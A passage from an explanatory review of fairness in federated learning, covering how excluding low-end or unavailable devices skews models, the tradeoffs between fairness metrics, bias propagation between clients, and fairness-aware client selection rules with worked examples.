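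Since Meta's data are private, Maeng and colleagues also built a public simulator called RF2. It takes an existing dataset of people and the items they clicked on, and assigns each person a made-up device tier that depends on their tastes:

1. Start with the most popular item and draw three random probabilities, one for each tier, that add up to 1.
2. Use those probabilities to assign a tier to everyone who clicked on the item.
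3. Move to the next most popular item and do the same for people who don't have a tier yet.

A setting called α controls how uneven the probabilities are. When α is high, users in every tier have similar tastes, as they would under random assignment, and when it is low, fans of a given item mostly end up in the same tier. RF2 calculates the change in each tier's accuracy as a percentage of what it was before. It then measures unfairness as the largest difference in that change between any two tiers. If low-end devices lose 10% and high-end devices gain 2%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

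The simulations used two recommendation models and advertising data from 1.14 million users of the shopping site Taobao. When device tiers were assigned at random, excluding low-end devices produced a gap of 1.84% with one model and 1.06% with the other. When tiers depended strongly on users' tastes, the gaps were 29% and 43.7%, or 15.8 and 41 times as large. These multiples compare two simulated settings, while the 17.6 figure compares one group with the average in the same setting, so they don't confirm one another.

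The simulations, unlike the production result, come with absolute sizes, and these are large. Maeng and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks an item someone clicked on above one they didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Both models started at slightly under 0.6. A tier that lost 16% of that would get recommendations no better than chance.

But the tiers were probably more extreme than real ones. Maeng and colleagues compare their production data to an α of 0.5. The 29% gap seems to come from their most skewed setting, an α of 0.005, since the gap had fallen to 22.4% at 0.05. With film ratings instead of adverts, the gaps were about a tenth as large on average across the methods tested. Maeng and colleagues suspect this is because people largely agree on which films are good, so a model can learn one group's preferences from another's.

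At an α of 0.05, excluding low-end devices reduced overall accuracy on the Taobao data by only 1.26%, even though the gap between tiers was 22.4%. An operator who checked only the overall figure could easily have decided that excluding those devices would speed up training with little loss of accuracy.

### Later tests with real phones

In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion test with real device tiers and a different task, training a model to predict where a phone would go next. They used a mobile operator's records of 53,253 phones in one European capital over two weeks in 2024, and sorted 178 phone models into tiers by age, price and speed. People with high-tier phones tended to travel further and visit more varied places, so here too the tiers held different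 data.

As at Meta, leaving low-tier phones out of training widened the gap between tiers but hardly changed the average error, which went from 737.3 to 737.7 metres. The study measures unfairness by how much of the variation in errors the phone's tier accounts for, and this measure got 16.23% worse. With a second training method, designed to cope better with varied data, the published figures imply that it got about 22% worse.

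Like Meta's ratio, a relative change doesn't show how large the problem is. If tier accounted for 1% of the variation before, it would account for 1.16% afterwards. The researchers also trained on three large pools of phone records instead of on the phones themselves, so their result shows what happens when a tier's data are missing, but not how often real phones would drop out.

Excluding a type of phone from training doesn't always hurt its owners. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, used nine phones from three manufacturers to photograph the same pictures on a monitor in a dark room, so only the phones' cameras and image processing could make the data differ. They then left each type of phone out of training in turn and tested the resulting model on that phone's photos. Accuracy fell for the Galaxy S9 but generally rose for several older phones, including the Galaxy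 S6 and the Nexus 5X.

Taking part in training more often didn't guarantee high accuracy either. When Kim and colleagues had phones take part in proportion to their market share, the Galaxy S22 took part third most often but had the lowest accuracy of the nine phone types.

The difference from the other two studies is probably due to what the model could have learned from the missing phones. It can learn what an ambulance looks like from someone else's pictures, and sharper pictures may be more useful for training, but it can't learn the tastes or daily journeys of people whose phones are missing. Excluding phones is therefore more likely to do harm when the model has to learn about their owners, as models for keyboards and recommenders do.

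### From phones to people

All these results concern tiers of phones, but most people who worry about biased models are worried about groups of people. People often link the two by assuming that cheap phones belong to disadvantaged people. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), for example, states that a device's capabilities often correlate strongly with its owner's demographic and socioeconomic status.

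Zanella and colleagues measured part of this link by estimating where each phone's owner lived from where the phone spent its nights, then looking up how deprived that neighbourhood was on an official index that combines income, employment, health and other indicators. Low-tier phones were more common in deprived neighbourhoods, and the difference was statistically significant but very small. Whatever cutoff defines a deprived neighbourhood, the share of low-tier owners living in one is within 5 percentage points of the share for mid-tier owners and within 3 points of the share for high-tier owners.

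The link between phones and individual income may be stronger than this, since rich and poor people often live in the same neighbourhood. The study also covers only one wealthy city. Differences between places can be much larger, as the same operator's figures for the whole country show:

| Phone tier | Share in the capital, 2024 | Share nationwide, 2022 | Capital ÷ nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
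| High | 48.5% | 16.2% | 3.0 |
| Mid | 29.4% | 43.2% | 0.68 |
| Low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 0.54 |

If the operator trained a model on phones in the capital and offered it to the whole country, the last column would show the representation ratios. These ratios are approximate because the two sets of figures come from different years and the researchers defined the tiers separately for each. Still, an operator who trains where phones are easiest to reach could easily miss half the low-tier phones that a representative sample would include.

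The evidence on charging and Wi-Fi in these studies is country-level. Yang and colleagues at Google say that many people in developing countries lack reliable power or unmetered networks, and cite a 2009 report on energy access from the United Nations Development Programme and the World Health Organization. This supports a concern about a model trained across several countries, but it doesn't show which people within a country are missing.

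These studies don't establish the rest of the chain. None measured how charging habits or Wi-Fi access vary with income, age or ethnicity, or compared the finished model's accuracy between such groups. The logs from 136,000 phones show which phones were absent, but the simulation assigned those phones other people's data. Meta's results show that preferences and accuracy loss differed by device tier, but not who owned the devices. The Taobao data include gender and occupation, but RF2's device tiers are artificial, so it can't show what kinds of people own cheap phones.

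When the type of phone people own is only weakly related to their social group, a large loss of accuracy for the owners of excluded phones can produce almost no gap between groups. The differences that Zanella and colleagues found would mean, at most, that about 23% of phone owners in the more deprived half of the city's neighbourhoods have a low-tier phone, compared with 21% in the other half. If excluding low-tier phones lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points for each of their owners and didn't affect anyone else, the gap in average accuracy between the two halves would be only about a quarter of a point.

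That calculation assumes that everyone with a low-tier phone loses equally. The gap could be much wider if the people who lose most are those whose language or habits differ from the majority's, and they are concentrated in the deprived half. An operator can find out only by measuring the finished model's accuracy for those groups.

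## How the mix of participants changes the model

Federated Averaging fits a model to the clients that take part, weighting each in proportion to how often it participates. Changing the mix of clients can narrow the gap between two groups in some cases but not in others, depending on how the groups' data differ.

### What training on selected clients minimises

Suppose an operator wants the lowest average loss over all clients, where F_k(w) is the loss, or error, on client k's data of a model with parameters w. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, worked out what happens when each client k joins each round with its own fixed probability p_k and the server weights all updates equally. Training then minimises a different average:

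h(w) = Σ p_k F_k(w) / Σ p_k

A client that takes part half as often as another counts half as much, and one that never takes part doesn't count at all. If the server also weights each update by the client's number of examples, n_k, then client k counts in proportion to p_k × n_k, where p_k is its probability of taking part. The operator usually doesn't know these probabilities, and so doesn't know exactly what mix of clients the model is being fitted to.

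The size of the cohort matters too if it changes from round to round. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, give the exact weight when the server takes a plain average of whatever arrives:

weight of client k = Σ q(S) / |S|, summed over the cohorts S that include k

Here q(S) is the chance that cohort S forms and |S| is the number of clients in it. Suppose night rounds use 100 phones and noon rounds use 50. Each phone's update then makes up 1/100 of the average at night and 1/50 at noon, so a noon phone has twice as much influence each time it takes part. An operator who only counts how often each phone takes part would miss this difference in influence.

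Rahimi and Kalogerias proved that training converges to the minimum of this weighted average if every client's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum). Neural networks don't meet that condition. Both results also assume that a client's chance of taking part stays the same from round to round, but phones' availability changes with the time of day. For a real system, the formulas can therefore be used to judge which clients count most, but they don't describe the finished model exactly.

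### Two groups and one parameter

A small example shows what this weighting does to groups. Group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. The model has a single parameter w. The best value for A is 0 and the best value for B is 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value, so A's loss is w² and B's is (1 − w)². If B supplies a share s of the updates, training minimises

(1 − s) w² + s (1 − w)²

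The slope of this expression is 2(w − s), which is zero at w = s, so the model settles at B's share of the updates.

Suppose B's clients take part at a quarter of the rate of A's. B's share is then 0.2 × 0.25 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 5.9%. The table compares this with three other mixes:

| B's share of updates | Rate of a B client relative to an A client | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss over the population |
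|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.886 | 0.180 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Raising B's share from 5.9% to a proportional 20% undoes the harm of exclusion. B's loss falls by more than a quarter, and the average loss across the population reaches its minimum. But B's loss is still 16 times A's. Four in five people belong to A, so the model with the lowest average loss is close to the one that suits A best.

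To close the gap, B has to supply half of the updates, which is 2.5 times its share of the population, and each B client has to take part four times as often as each A client. The average loss is then 0.250, higher than when B was mostly missing, so someone who cares only about the average would prefer to leave most of B out.

An operator can also choose a share between these extremes. In this example the gap between the groups is 1 − 2s, and the average loss is 0.16 + (s − 0.2)². As B's share rises from 20%, the gap shrinks steadily, while the average loss rises slowly at first and then faster. Going from 20% to 30% closes a third of the remaining gap and adds a ninth as much to the average loss as closing it completely would. At a share of about 34%, the average loss is 0.180, the same as under the original exclusion, but B's loss is 0.43 instead of 0.886.

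The example assumes that the model has seen enough data from both groups, so the only problem is that they need different things. In practice a model can also do badly on a group because it has seen too little of it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss as

loss for group g ≈ σ² / (n_g)^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The constants p and q set how quickly more data helps, σ² and τ² set how much it helps, and δ is the loss that remains however much data there is. When these constants are the same for every group, the mix that minimises the population's average loss over-represents the minority, because an extra example is more useful where there are few.

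With p = 1, for instance, each group's best share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group with 20% of the people should then supply a third of the data, which lowers the average of the first term by 10% compared with proportional shares. Over-representing the group up to that point makes the model more accurate on average and more even across groups.

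Whether low participation leaves a smaller group short of examples depends on how much data the group has. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 19.5 million turns, so a group with a fifth of the users would still contribute plenty of examples even if it took part at a quarter of the normal rate. A small language community could run short, as could an ethnic group with only a few hundred patients across a network of hospitals.

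### When the mix makes no difference

If the best value is instead 0 for both groups, the model settles at 0 whatever B's share is, and even leaving B out entirely does no harm. This may be roughly what happened in the camera experiment by Kim and colleagues, where leaving out several older phones generally didn't make the model worse on photos from those phones.

Alternatively, suppose both groups have the same best value, 0, but B's labels contain random mistakes that no model could predict, which add 0.3 to B's loss. The gap is then 0.3 for every mix. B looks neglected, and a rule that favours clients with high loss would keep choosing B's clients, but only better labels would help them.

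The mix also matters less if the model can distinguish the groups. A keyboard model that takes the language setting as an input can in effect learn one parameter for A and another for B. It then reaches the best value for both groups as long as some of B's clients take part, and B's share affects only how long that takes. Without any clients from B, the model never learns B's parameter, so enrolling some of them matters more than getting the exact proportion right.

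Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how much a group's share of the training data matters, using real data: chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. For each way of splitting the data in two, such as by sex, age or type of image, they took a partly trained model and continued its training on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

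On the three real-world datasets (all but the coloured digits), the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the training data ranged from 0 to 0.14. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any of their X-rays. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Even at the steepest slope, a realistic change in selection, such as raising a group from 12.5% to 30% of the training data, would add only about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy if the relationship is linear.

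Alloula and colleagues tested three traits that an operator would naturally use to pick groups: scarcity in the original training data, poor performance by the original model, and imbalanced labels. None consistently predicted which groups gained more. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but adding more of their data didn't reduce the model's loss on them.

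A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups in the numbers it computes just before making a prediction. If, among people with the same correct answer, those numbers are distributed almost identically for both groups, one decision rule works for both, as when A and B share a best value. Alloula and colleagues proved that, in that case, retraining only the model's last layer on a different mix can't change one group's accuracy much without also changing the other's. An operator could check this before redesigning selection, although the check requires some data labelled by group. The researchers trained their models on data held in one place, so their experiments show the effect of the mix without the dropouts and local training of a federated system.

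### Why random selection is already unbiased

Papers on client selection often use "unbiased" in a narrow statistical sense. *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2021) defines a selection rule as unbiased if the expected result of a round equals the result of using every client. Uniform random sampling can meet this definition because every client has the same chance of being chosen. If 20% of the enrolled clients belong to B, B's clients make up 20% of the cohort on average.

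The formula for combining updates also has to match how clients are drawn. *Clustered Sampling* (2021) points out that some versions of Federated Averaging don't meet the definition even when clients are drawn uniformly. Suppose two clients hold 100 and 900 examples and the server picks one of them at random each round. The chosen client gets all the weight however many examples it holds, so both clients count equally in the long run. If both took part in the same round, their weights would be 0.1 and 0.9. This discrepancy becomes small with hundreds of clients per cohort.

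If a uniform draw already has the right average, another unbiased rule can only reduce the random variation around it. A cohort of ten from a large pool with 20% B will contain no clients from B in 11% of rounds and four or more in 12%. If the one-parameter model moved all the way to each cohort's mix, these swings would add 0.016 to the expected loss of both groups. An operator could avoid that by always drawing eight clients from A and two from B, but the losses would still be 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. With 100 clients per round, the swings would add only 0.0016, so removing them would help little.

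The theoretical results about such rules therefore concern speed. *Optimal Client Sampling for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that its rule's convergence guarantees fall between those for sampling clients uniformly and those for using every client. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) shows, for a relative of Federated Averaging, that sampling only some clients can slow training even when every client has the same objective.

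Training speed can still affect fairness if the operator stops early, because the model will perform worse for a group whose patterns it learns late. The difference disappears with enough training rounds.

A selection rule is also unbiased only with respect to the pool it draws from. In the earlier example of an app with a million users, people with older phones are 30% of the users, but their phones are only 15.2% of those available, so a uniform draw from the available phones will pick older ones 15.2% of the time on average. A claim of unbiased selection therefore can't be judged without knowing which clients the rule could choose from. An operator who wants to change what the model is fitted to has to enrol different clients or give some of them more turns or more weight.

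### When a better model has a larger SPD

A change in selection can improve the model for a neglected group while making one common fairness measure look worse. Return to the app that offers a heart check, and suppose that 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men need one. The first version of the model trained on very few women's phones. The second includes more of them, and its predictions for men stay the same:

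| | Women, first version | Women, second version | Men, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the check and get the offer | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Need the check and get no offer | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Do not need it but get the offer | 28 | 8 | 10 |
| Do not need it and get no offer | 52 | 72 | 40 |
| Rate of offers | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

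The second version offers checks to more of the women who need one and to far fewer of those who don't. The EOD goes from −0.2 to 0, and worst-group accuracy rises from 0.64 to 0.80. But the SPD goes from −0.10 to −0.26. The first version was closer to parity only because it offered so many women unnecessary checks.

Even a perfect model would have a nonzero SPD here, as in the earlier heart-check table. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that a perfect model's SPD equals the difference in base rates (the share of each group for whom the positive prediction is correct). That difference is −0.3 here, so improving the model can move its SPD away from zero.

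Forcing the SPD to zero makes some errors unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ. A group's rate of positive predictions can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. So if both groups get offers at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Here that difference is 30 percentage points, so the model must be wrong for at least, for example, 15% of each group or 30% of one. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a bound of this kind and shows that it can't be improved in general.

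An operator can't get around this by also requiring equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, a model can have an SPD of zero and the same true and false positive rates for both groups only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. The model would then be just as likely to offer the check to people who don't need it as to people who do.

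All of this assumes the labels are correct. If the data record who was referred for a check in the past, and doctors referred too few women, the lower base rate for women is partly a result of discrimination. That error would carry over into the EOD and accuracy, whereas the SPD doesn't use the labels. An operator has to decide how far to trust the labels before choosing which measure a new selection rule should improve.

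### How biased clients affect the others

Clients can also differ in how unfair their data are, and averaging their models can pass that unfairness on to other clients. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with US census data, treating the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients with 1,000 training examples each. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. Another model predicted whether people in celebrity photos were young. Every client took part in every round, so client selection couldn't have caused any of the differences in the results.

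They compared each federated model with models that the clients trained alone and with one trained on all the data in one place. The table gives the largest difference between groups in the true or false positive rate, measured on each client's own population and averaged over the clients:

| Task and groups | Trained alone | All data in one place | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
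| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in photos, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Chang and Shokri conclude that joining a federation can make a client's model less fair, and that the federated algorithm itself adds bias. The income and photo results support this, but the health insurance and employment results don't. On those two tasks, federated training narrowed every gap and did about as well as training on pooled data. For income by sex, more than half of the increase in the gap also appears with pooled data, so much of it seems to come from the other states' data rather than the federated algorithm.

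The states' mixes of sex and race differed more in the income data than in the other two census tasks, which may be why the harm appeared there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm also appeared with the photos, which were spread over the clients at random.

Clients that had the most biased models when training alone tended to get a fairer model from the federation, while those that had the least biased models tended to get a less fair one. This is partly because all the clients receive the same model, so an unusually large starting gap will usually shrink and a small one will usually grow.

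Chang and Shokri measured each client's influence more directly. In every round, they recalculated the global model without that client's update, measured how the gap changed for each of the other clients, and added up these changes over all of training. Leaving out a more biased client's update tended to reduce the gap for the others, and leaving out a less biased client's update tended to increase it. This is similar to a selection rule skipping a client for one round. It doesn't show what would happen if the client were left out of every round, because later rounds would then start from a different model.

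They also found that much of the income model's bias was in the parameters that acted directly on one input, sex. These made up 104 of the 1,792 parameters they examined. Biased clients made them larger during local training, and averaging carried the increase into the global model. Dividing them by ten in the finished model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96. Few keyboard models have an input for sex, and a model that infers it from other inputs would probably spread the effect over many more parameters.

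In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) left sex, marital status and race out of the model's inputs. They used 20 of the same census clients and removed records so that ten had data biased by sex and the other ten by marital status. All their federated models used a method for reducing bias, but only some clients ended up with less disparity than they could achieve by training a fair model alone. More clients gained in accuracy than in fairness. Clients can therefore benefit unevenly even when the model's inputs exclude sensitive attributes, though this test differs from Chang and Shokri's because it used artificially biased data and added fairness methods.

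Corbucci and colleagues then split the clients into two federations according to which bias they wanted to reduce. Disparity fell for both attributes, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a form of selection because it determines which model each client's updates go into. However, it produces two models instead of one, and clients have to reveal how biased their data are.

Later work on language models gives less clear results. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three clients either ordinary instructions or stereotyped answers about groups such as women or religious minorities. They measured a model's bias by how far its rate of preferring stereotyped sentences was from 50%. Meta's Llama 3 scored 19.7 before this training. After training with Federated Averaging, it scored 18.2 when no client had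 stereotyped data, 21.1 when one did, 19.8 when two did and 20.3 when all three did.

The score does not rise with each biased client added, as it would if these clients simply pulled the average towards themselves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting data make the model worse than uniformly biased data do. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that averaging clients with opposite biases can produce more bias than any of them has. But the differences are small, and each score is an average of only three runs, so chance could also explain the order of the scores.

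Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of clients taking part. With another model, Phi-3, the score was 17.5 when all three clients took part and 16.7 when three of ten did. They suggest that partial participation may reduce the spread of bias. However, they kept the number of biased clients at three while increasing the total to ten, so a smaller proportion of the pool was biased. That alone could explain the lower score. To separate the two effects, they would have to keep the pool the same and change only which clients take part.

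## Selecting for equal turns, varied data or high loss

An operator who doesn't know its users' demographic groups can still select clients by how often they have taken part, how much their data or updates differ, or how badly the current model does on their data, instead of by speed. Researchers have built selection rules on all three criteria, and several of them call the result fair. Whether such a rule also narrows a gap between demographic groups depends on how closely its criterion tracks group membership.

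### A queue that grows while a client waits

The simplest rule for equal turns is round robin, in which no client gets a second turn until every client has had a first. Rules that balance turns against another goal often use a virtual queue. This is a number kept for each client, which grows while the client waits and drops when it takes part. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning*, give the queue of an earlier rule called RBCS-F:

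Q_i(t+1) = max(0, Q_i(t) + η − x_i(t))

Here Q_i(t) is client i's queue in round t, and x_i(t) is 1 if the server selects the client in that round and 0 otherwise. η is the share of rounds promised to every client, which Shi and colleagues set to m/N, where m is the number of places per round and N is the number of clients. As long as no queue keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, every client gets its promised share in the long run.

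RBCS-F weighs this queue against how quickly a client can exchange models with the server. FairFedCS, which Shi and colleagues propose as an improvement, uses a client's reputation r_i instead of its speed. It also makes the queue grow by r_i × m/N per round of waiting, so clients with a good reputation gain priority faster. In each round the server takes the m clients with the highest scores:

score = σ × r_i + Q_i

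The setting σ, which was 0.6 in the experiments, determines how much reputation counts compared with waiting.

Suppose clients A, B and C have reputations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the server picks one client per round. The table shows the queues at the start of each round and the client with the highest score, for both kinds of queue.

| Round | Equal growth (RBCS-F): A, B, C | Pick | Growth by reputation (FairFedCS): A, B, C | Pick |
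|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A | 0, 0, 0 | A |
| 2 | 0, 0.33, 0.33 | B | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | B |
| 3 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | A | 0.3, 0, 0.2 | A |
| 4 | 0, 0.33, 1 | C | 0, 0.2, 0.3 | B |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 | B | 0.3, 0, 0.4 | A |
| 6 | 0.67, 0, 0.67 | A | 0, 0.2, 0.5 | C |
| 7 | 0, 0.33, 1 | C | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | A |

With equal growth, C's wait raises its score to 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 by round 4, above A's 0.54 and B's 0.69. The order C, B, A then repeats, so each device gets the same number of turns. With growth by reputation, the picks settle into a six-round cycle in which A gets three turns, B two and C one, in exact proportion to their reputations.

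A client's reputation is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), where a counts the rounds in which its update raised the model's accuracy on the server's test set and b counts the rounds in which it lowered it. A new client starts at 0.5, and a client with two helpful rounds and six harmful ones has 0.3. If the test set contains little text in a minority dialect, an update that helps speakers of that dialect and slightly hurts everyone else will count as harmful, and the clients who sent it will get fewer turns. Shi and colleagues recognise that clients with difficult examples may also get a poor reputation early in training. This is one reason their rule never excludes a client completely.

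### What a 19.6% gain in fairness measures

Shi and colleagues report that FairFedCS achieved 19.6% higher fairness than RBCS-F. The measure is a version of Jain's fairness index:

index = (Σ y_i/z_i)² / (n × Σ (y_i/z_i)²)

Here y_i is the number of turns client i has had, n is the number of clients, and z_i is the quality of the client's data. Quality depends on how many kinds of image the client has and how many of its images are free of added noise. The index reaches 1 when turns are exactly proportional to quality. Its average over six settings was 0.739 for FairFedCS and 0.543 for RBCS-F, so the 19.6% is a difference of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1.

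Dividing by quality can reverse the ranking of the two rules. If the quality of A, B and C's data equals their reputations, the FairFedCS split of six rounds (three, two and one turns) scores 1, while an equal split of two turns each scores 0.82. If the index counted only turns, the equal split would score 1 and the FairFedCS split 0.86. RBCS-F aims for equal turns, so it does badly on an index that rewards giving more turns to devices with better data. Random selection averaged 0.540, almost the same as RBCS-F.

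The index measures participation, not how well the model works for anyone. On performance, Shi and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They simulated 40 clients, selecting four per round, on two standard collections of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Accuracy averaged 69.5% for FairFedCS, 67.3% for random selection and 65.9% for RBCS-F.

In four of the six settings, only three clients had images of a certain class. Those clients are the closest the experiment comes to a neglected group, and Shi and colleagues suggest that FairFedCS selects them often enough for the model to learn the rare class. They don't report accuracy on that class, which would have tested this directly.

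*FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), a system designed for connected cars, uses fixed limits instead of a queue. A client must sit out a minimum number of rounds between turns and can't exceed a maximum number of turns. The server guarantees a place to any client it has passed over for long enough, then fills the remaining places at random. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the quality-adjusted index was 0.816, compared with 0.539 for ordinary Federated Averaging. The best accuracy within 100 rounds was 70.9%, compared with 57.7%.

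This large gain could come from suspensions rather than fair turns. To stop sabotage, FairEquityFL also suspends clients when the model's accuracy or loss gets sharply worse in the rounds they take part in, and the experiment doesn't separate the two mechanisms. An honest client with unusual data could be suspended too, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out whether the suspended clients are really malicious.

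### Whether equal turns cost accuracy

Giving turns to slow or noisy clients might make the model worse. In *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025) examined whether fairness is worth the risk of a worse model when devices are unreliable. They simulated 50 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds. Two of the rules they tested always chose the fastest clients, one by processor speed and the other by connection speed. Two others balanced speed against past turns. RBFF divides a client's speed by one plus its number of past turns, while a simplified RBCS-F subtracts a penalty for past turns instead of keeping a queue.

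The table gives the results when each client ran at a constant speed and held only two classes of image. EMNIST is another collection of handwritten characters. The index here is Jain's index of turns, without any adjustment for quality.

| Selection | Index of turns | Accuracy, EMNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Hours, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 31.6% | 68.1% | 18.9% | 5.1 |
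| RBFF | 0.87–0.88 | 35.0% | 68.9% | 20.7% | 4.7 |
| RBCS-F, simplified | 0.73–0.78 | 29.9% | 61.7% | 24.4% | 4.8 |
| Fastest processors | 0.40 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 16.2% | 3.7 |
| Fastest connections | 0.40 | 28.6% | 63.3% | 24.4% | 4.5 |

Random selection gave devices more equal turns than either rule designed for fairness, because those rules also favour speed. Making turns more equal takes longer, but accuracy does not consistently fall as fairness increases, and Zaland and colleagues conclude that the two need not conflict.

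An index of 0.40 means that the same 20 clients took every turn and the other 30 never trained. On CIFAR-10, one such set of 20 produced a model with 16.2% accuracy and another produced 24.4%, so accuracy depended heavily on which clients happened to be fast. When every client held a similar mix of classes, leaving out 30 of the 50 didn't reduce accuracy on any of the three datasets. This fits the theory in the previous section that excluding clients matters only if their data differs from the data used in training.

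Zaland and colleagues made the devices unreliable by drawing new speeds for every client in every round. All five rules then scored at least 0.95 on the index, even the two that always took the fastest clients, because no client stayed slow for long. The results with fixed speeds are closer to the situation of people with old phones, which are slow in every round. In those results, speed-based selection shut most clients out entirely. The study doesn't report how accuracy varied between clients or groups, so it doesn't show how well the model performed for the excluded clients.

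### Clients that stand in for all the others

Another family of rules tries to get varied data into each cohort. DivFL, a method from Balakrishnan and colleagues, looks for a few clients whose updates can represent everyone's. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating Full Participation*, develop the same idea and minimise this quantity:

total mismatch = Σ_i min ‖g_i − g_j‖², where the minimum is over the clients j in the cohort

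Here g_i is the gradient from client i, meaning the direction in which its data would push the model. The formula pairs each client with the selected client whose gradient is most similar, then adds up the differences between the paired gradients. Checking every possible cohort would take too long, so the server adds one client at a time, choosing the one that reduces the total most. It then weights each selected client by the number of clients paired with it.

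Suppose eight clients belong to group A and two to group B, and gradients are nearly identical within each group. For a cohort of two, this rule picks one client from each group, because any other pair would leave one group badly matched. A random pair would include a client from B only 38% of the time. But the rule then gives the client from A a weight of 8 and the client from B a weight of 2. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the model would still settle at 0.2, and the loss for B would be 16 times the loss for A.

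This is because a method that emulates full participation can at best reproduce the model that full participation would give. If the server weighted the two clients equally, it would close the gap in this example but would no longer emulate full participation.

DivFL can also keep choosing the same clients, because the best representatives in one round are often still the best in the next. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, it selected the same five of 100 clients for nearly 250 rounds. Their own method, LongFed, therefore also tries to give clients with similar data similar numbers of turns. For each client, the server finds the client with similar data whose share of turns differs most from the first client's. It keeps one queue that grows when the first client's share is too far above the second's and another that grows when it is too far below.

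Li and colleagues prove that the model's expected squared distance from the best model shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, down to a remainder. The remainder depends on how poorly the selected clients represent all clients, and it is zero only if every client takes part. Like most such proofs, theirs assumes bowl-shaped losses.

In tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five or ten of 100 clients taking part per round, LongFed came close to the accuracy of full participation. When each client held a single class of clothing, it did about 20% better than the other rules tested, except DivFL, which performed similarly.

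Li and colleagues measure fairness by how much the number of turns varies among clients with similar data. If the server never selected anyone from group B, all of B's clients would have zero turns, so this measure would not detect their exclusion. They recognise that the second principle alone could leave out a whole cluster, and rely on the first to prevent it. They don't report how accuracy varied between clients. LongFed also begins with a round that includes every client, which is easy with 100 simulated clients but unrealistic with millions of phones.

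### Covering every kind of label

*FLIPS* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) compares clients by their labels instead of their gradients. Each client reports how many examples it has of each label, and a program in a trusted execution environment puts clients with a similar mix in the same cluster. The server fills the cohort by going through the clusters in turn and taking the client from each that has been picked least often. If some clients drop out, the server adds extra clients from the same clusters in the next round, so that training doesn't lose their kind of data.

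Two of the four datasets are medical. One contains heartbeats, most of them normal, and the other contains images of skin lesions, most of them of one type. Bhope and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each label and then average the results, so a rare abnormal heartbeat counts as much as a common normal one. These are the best results within 400 rounds of Federated Averaging, with 200 clients, 20% of them selected per round, and the more uneven of two ways of distributing the labels:

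| Selection | Heartbeats | Skin lesions | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.9% | 46.8% | 82.4% |
| Oort | 63.0% | 62.1% | 86.6% |
| FLIPS | 73.3% | 64.8% | 90.6% |

When 20% of the selected clients failed to report, accuracy on heartbeat data was 72.7% with FLIPS and 42.8% with Oort, which favours fast clients with high error.

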